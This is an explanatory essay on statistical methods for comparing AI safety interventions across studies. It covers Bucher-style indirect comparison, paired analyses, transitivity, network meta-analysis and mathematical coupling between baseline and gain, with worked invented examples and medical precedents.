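A reanalysis can show whether one intervention's gain is real, but a developer choosing between two interventions may find that no study has tested both. Doctors often have this problem with drugs, because many trials compare a drug with a placebo rather than with rival drugs. Medical statisticians use indirect comparison, which links two studies through a treatment that both tested.

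### Linking two studies through a common comparator

Suppose that study 1 tests intervention A against a comparator C, and study 2 tests intervention B against the same C, each with its own prompts. Bucher and colleagues (1997), in *The results of direct and indirect treatment comparisons in meta-analysis*, proposed comparing the two effects against the comparator instead of the two final scores. The odds ratio here is the odds of failure under the first intervention named divided by the odds under the second, so a value below 1 favours the first. On a log scale, the method is a subtraction:

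log OR(A vs B) = log OR(A vs C) − log OR(B vs C)

Although the effects are subtracted, their variances add, because the errors in both studies make the result less certain:

variance(A vs B) = variance(A vs C) + variance(B vs C)

Each arm (one version of the model run on one set of prompts) adds 1/(number of failures) + 1/(number of safe responses) to the variance. In this invented example, each arm has 200 prompts.

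| | Failures with the intervention | Failures with C | Odds ratio against C | Variance of its log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, intervention A | 20 (10%) | 40 (20%) | 0.44 | 0.087 |
| Study 2, intervention B | 40 (20%) | 100 (50%) | 0.25 | 0.051 |

The logs of the two odds ratios are −0.811 and −1.386. Their difference is 0.575, which converts back to an odds ratio of 1.8, meaning the odds of failure under A are 1.8 times those under B. The variances add to 0.138, which gives a standard error of 0.37 and a 95% interval for the odds ratio of about 0.9 to 3.7. B looks better despite its higher failure rate, but the interval includes 1, so we can't tell from these data which is better. If A's effect carried over to study 2, A would fail on about 31% of the prompts there, compared with B's 20%.

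Someone who ignored C and compared A's 10% directly with B's 20% would get an odds ratio of 0.44 (interval 0.25 to 0.79) and conclude that A was clearly better. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical trials, warns against this shortcut. Its chapter *Undertaking network meta-analyses* (Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) explains that pooling single arms from different trials loses the benefit of randomly assigning patients within each trial. A safety study doesn't randomise models, but it does run both versions on the same prompts with the same judge, and the shortcut loses the benefit of that too.

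The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. A lowers the failure rate by 10 points relative to C and B lowers it by 30, so B leads by 20 points, with an interval of 9 to 31. This lead looks decisive only because of the floor effect, since A could not have removed 30 points from a rate of 20%. If we use the ratio of failure rates instead of odds, A's rate is an estimated 1.25 times B's, with an interval of 0.7 to 2.3, which, like the odds ratio, does not show which intervention is better.

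An indirect comparison needs a lot of data because it includes the sampling error of four arms. The two studies would need about 650 prompts in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one estimated here.

### When both versions answer the same prompts

The variance formula assumes that the arms are independent, as they are when different patients receive each treatment. But most safety studies test the intervention and its comparator on the same prompts, so pairing the results by prompt usually narrows the interval for the comparison between studies, as it does for a single gain.

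If a and c are the two failure rates, n is the number of prompts and q is the share of prompts on which both versions fail, pairing lowers the variance of the log odds ratio by

2(q − ac) / [n × a(1 − a) × c(1 − c)]

When the two versions' failures are unrelated, q equals ac and pairing changes nothing. If instead C also failed on 16 of the 20 prompts where A failed in study 1, and on 34 of the 40 where B failed in study 2, the combined variance would fall from 0.138 to 0.079. The interval for A against B would then run from 1.03 to 3.1. The estimate would still be 1.8, but B's lead would just reach statistical significance.

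An analyst with results for individual prompts can also use a paired bootstrap, which draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps both versions' results on each prompt together, and recalculates the effect thousands of times. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of a safety prompt for medical language models, used 10,000 resamples. If a study ran each prompt several times, the analyst should resample whole prompts with all their answers, because eight answers to one prompt provide much less information than answers to eight different prompts.

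The same study used McNemar's test, another common test for paired results, which considers only the prompts where the two versions' results differ. In study 1, A alone would have failed on 4 prompts and C alone on 24, a ratio of 0.17. That ratio estimates an effect on prompts of matched difficulty, while the 0.44 above compares overall failure rates. Using one kind of ratio for study 1 and the other for study 2 would create a difference between A and B that the interventions did not cause.

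### Whether the effects carry over

The confidence interval covers only sampling error. Interpreting the result as a comparison of A and B also requires assuming that A's effect relative to C would have been the same on study 2's model and prompts, and that B's would have been the same on study 1's. Chaimani and colleagues call this requirement transitivity. It fails if the studies differ in an effect modifier, which is anything that changes how well an intervention works relative to C. An effect modifier might be disease severity in a medical study, or the target model's earlier safety training, the type of prompt or the number of attempts in a safety study.

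The comparator also has to be the same in both studies. Chaimani and colleagues give the example of dietary advice, which is not really one treatment if patients see a dietitian weekly in one set of trials and monthly in the other. A training method run with different settings raises the same problem. Suppose study 2's team tuned C badly, and a well-tuned version would have failed on 35% of the prompts instead of 50%. The odds ratio of A to B would fall from 1.8 to 0.96, and B's lead would disappear. An indirect comparison is therefore as vulnerable to a weak baseline as the gains it is calculated from.

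Zheng and colleagues ran A3, MAGIC and ReSI on the same models with the same prompts and judge, so their results can be used to test transitivity. Suppose that one paper had published only their comparison of MAGIC with A3 on Ministral, and another only their comparison of ReSI with A3 on DeepSeek. An indirect comparison through A3 on the 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts would put the odds of failure under ReSI at 1.07 times those under MAGIC, with an interval of 0.56 to 2.1. The direct odds ratio is 0.27 on Ministral and 0.03 on DeepSeek, both far outside that interval. If the two papers had swapped models, the indirect estimate would have been 0.007. The comparator, prompts and judge were the same throughout, so the errors come from the change of model, and possibly also from chance differences between training runs.

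Such variation gives some idea of how much to trust the 1.8 in the invented example. The odds ratio of ReSI to A3 ranges from about 0.09 to 0.50 across Zheng and colleagues' four models, a more than fivefold difference. If the effects of A and B relative to C varied that much between settings, the interval for A against B would widen from 0.9–3.7 to roughly 0.2–19. Four models are too few to estimate the variation well, but it could matter much more than sampling error.

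The simplest way to check the assumption without repeating both studies is to list the likely effect modifiers and see whether the studies differ on them. A large difference in C's failure rate, like the 20% and 50% here, is a sign that the studies differ in some way, but it doesn't prove that the relative effects differ. An analyst with prompt-level results can also calculate A's effect separately for each type of prompt. If the odds ratio is about the same for easy and hard prompts, a difference in difficulty between the studies is less worrying. If a study covers several models, a test for an interaction between model and intervention can show whether the effect depends on the model. The medical safety-prompt study included such a test.

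Chaimani and colleagues add that we should be able to imagine one trial in which any patient could receive any of the treatments. For safety interventions, this means a developer should be able to apply A, B and C to the same model. Zheng and colleagues couldn't run MAGIC on Safin, for example, so estimating how MAGIC would perform on Safin wouldn't help anyone choose a method for that model.

### Two untreated models are not a common comparator

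Most safety studies measure their intervention against an untreated model, but "no intervention" can't link studies that use different models, because an untreated Llama and an untreated Qwen are different systems. The formula for an indirect comparison will still produce an answer if both are treated as the same baseline, so getting an answer doesn't show that the comparison is valid.

For example, A3 reduced the odds of failure by a factor of 31 on DeepSeek and 2.6 on Qwen. If these results came from separate papers on different interventions, an indirect comparison using the "untreated model" as the common control would make the first intervention appear 12 times as effective as the second, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 19. But both results are for A3, so the ratio doesn't measure a difference between interventions. Larger test sets would narrow the interval without fixing this problem.

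An untreated model can be a valid link if both studies used the same version of the same model with matching settings, and if transitivity holds across the two sets of prompts. If the studies share neither a comparator nor an untreated model, an indirect comparison isn't possible.

### Networks of studies

With more studies, the links can form a network. If one study compares A with C, another C with D and a third D with B, their effects can be added to compare A with B, though each link adds variance and another chance for transitivity to fail. Network meta-analysis estimates all the comparisons in such a network together. Where two interventions have both a direct and an indirect comparison, it combines them, giving more weight to the more precise one. *Twenty years of network meta analysis* (Ades et al., 2024), a review of continuing controversies about the method, lists some commonly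 stated views, including that it is as vulnerable to confounding as an observational study and that direct evidence is more reliable than indirect evidence.

If a network contains both direct and indirect evidence, the two estimates of the same effect can also be checked against each other. The difference between them is called the incoherence factor, and a large one suggests that transitivity has failed somewhere. Bucher and colleagues made this comparison for two drug treatments that prevent a type of pneumonia in people with HIV. The indirect odds ratio was 0.37, while trials that compared the treatments directly gave a risk ratio of 0.64, a much smaller benefit. Part of the gap arises because an odds ratio is further from 1 than a risk ratio for the same data. The test for a difference gave a p-value of 0.11, which doesn't show that the two estimates agree. Chaimani and colleagues warn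 that these tests often miss real incoherence because the estimates they compare are uncertain.

Medical researchers have used network meta-analysis to compare language models' medical knowledge, but not their safety. *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* (Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) combined 120 evaluations from 41 studies. It estimated that GPT-o1 scored 12.8 points higher than GPT-4, the reference model (interval 5.1 to 20.6), and that GPT-3.5 scored 22.6 points lower than GPT-4.

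Kasagga and colleagues also averaged each model's scores across studies, the single-arm pooling that the Cochrane chapter warns against. Those averages put GPT-3.5 26.4 points below GPT-4, a gap almost 4 points larger than the network estimate, perhaps because the two models did not always face the same exams. After adjusting for the model, scores were 7.7 points lower on the Chinese exam than on the American one, and 7.1 points higher on the German exam. After accounting for both model and exam, they attribute 88% of the remaining variation to real differences between the evaluations rather than to chance.

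A larger analysis shows that a ranking can be badly wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions*, reviewed 168 studies, of which 105 used questions with fixed answers. They ranked 30 entries on those questions using a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for entries more likely to be near the top. GPT-3 scored 0.77, well above ChatGPT-3.5 at 0.43 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 0.24. GPT-3 is unlikely to answer medical questions better than its successor, ChatGPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that some newer models ranked low because few studies had tested them. Differences in the questions used to test each model could have the same effect.

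Direct and indirect evidence disagreed significantly for three pairs on those questions, including Claude 2 and ChatGPT-4. A few such results can occur by chance when researchers test many pairs, but GPT-3's position is a good reason not to rely on the ranking even where the test found no disagreement. A third analysis, *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* (2026), compared the quality of exam questions written by different models and called for more direct comparisons with questions written by people.

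Nobody appears to have published an indirect comparison of two AI safety interventions. One reason may be that safety studies often test different models and use different comparators, which leaves few valid links between them.

### Why gains rise with the starting score

It is also misleading to adjust for unequal starts by fitting a line that relates gain to starting score across many studies. The gain is f₀ − f₁, so the starting score f₀ appears on both sides of the fit, and a study with a high f₀ will tend to have a large gain even if f₀ is unrelated to f₁.

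Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, discuss this problem in research on recovery from strokes. If r is the correlation between the starting and final scores, and k is the variance of the final scores divided by that of the starting scores, the correlation between the starting score and the gain is

(1 − r√k) / √(1 + k − 2r√k)

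When the scores are unrelated and vary equally, r is 0 and k is 1, so the result is 1/√2, or 0.71. (Goldsmith and colleagues subtract in the other order, so they get −0.71.) Even if someone shuffled the final scores among the studies at random, the starting score would still "explain" half the variation in the gains, on average. The usual significance test compares the correlation with zero, but here even unrelated scores would give 0.71.

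This problem, called mathematical coupling, is separate from regression to the mean, which comes from errors in measuring the starting score. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) explains that coupling comes from arithmetic and would remain even with perfect measurements, so correcting for one doesn't remove the other. The consequences can be serious. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes trials in which blood pressure drugs seemed to work better in patients with very high blood pressure, but the pattern disappeared under apparently appropriate analysis.

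Relative reductions don't help, because their formula also includes f₀. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* (Tu, 2016) shows that the usual test is misleading for percentage changes too. Tu's alternative checks whether the spread of the scores, divided by their mean, changed between the two measurements.

*Beyond Recall* (2026) ran into this problem when it tested whether a written behavioural specification improved an AI model's personalised answers, scored from 1 to 5. The subjects with the lowest starting scores had the largest gains. But the slope of final score against starting score was only 0.04, with an interval of −0.24 to 0.33, and final scores clustered around 2.44 regardless of starting score. The paper concludes that the specification doesn't help low scorers more in any meaningful sense, and that they gained more because they started further below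 that level.

Goldsmith and colleagues would probably read these results differently. The published slope and R² imply that the final scores had only about a fifth of the variance of the starting scores. By their argument, such a large fall in variance means that the change really depends on the starting score, even if that score can't predict the final one. Both readings fit a treatment that brings everyone to about the same level. A developer could then expect a larger gain from a worse start, but would have no reason to expect a better final score.

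*Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared pairs of language models question by question. Questions with low initial accuracy mostly improved and those with high initial accuracy mostly got worse, as regression to the mean would predict. But the losses were in physics for the Llama comparison and in law for the Qwen comparison. Regression alone would not produce different patterns by subject, so the study concludes that some of the changes were real.

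### Better ways to relate gains to starting scores

Oldham's method correlates the gain with the average of the starting and final scores, instead of with the starting score alone. The covariance between f₀ + f₁ and f₀ − f₁ is the variance of f₀ minus the variance of f₁, so the correlation is zero whenever the two variances are equal. In the example with unrelated scores, the method correctly gives 0 instead of 0.71. In effect, it tests whether the intervention has made the models more or less alike.

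Goldsmith and colleagues note that the method can't rule out a limit at the end of the scale, which is a serious weakness for safety results. Across A3's four target models, the starting failure rate has a correlation of 0.99 with the absolute reduction, and Oldham's version of the correlation is 0.98. A3 brought three of the four models below 5%, where the rates have little room to differ. Sampling error also shrinks as a failure rate nears zero. With 200 prompts, the standard error is about 3.5 points at a rate of 50% and 1.5 points at 5%, which would also make the final rates vary less than the starting rates.

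A more complete approach treats each study's true starting rate as unknown. The measured rate is then a noisy estimate of it, and the model fits all the studies together with an equation such as

reduction in log odds = α + β × true starting log odds

If β is zero, the odds ratio doesn't depend on how often the untreated model fails. Sharp and Thompson developed a Bayesian version of this method for medical trials and published it, with code, in *Statistics in Medicine*. Their version can also estimate the level of risk at which a treatment changes from helpful to harmful. For a safety intervention, that could be the starting failure rate below which training makes a model worse.

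In *The Relation between Treatment Benefit and Underlying Risk in Meta-analysis* (1996), Sharp, Thompson and Altman recommend either a more complex model of this kind or, preferably, relating the treatment's effect to patient characteristics measured at the start instead of to the starting risk. For AI models, these characteristics might be size, type of earlier safety training, or accuracy on a separate knowledge test. None of these is used to calculate the gain, so they don't create a correlation by arithmetic. Either approach needs results for the same intervention on many models, and A3's four would be too few to estimate β with any confidence.
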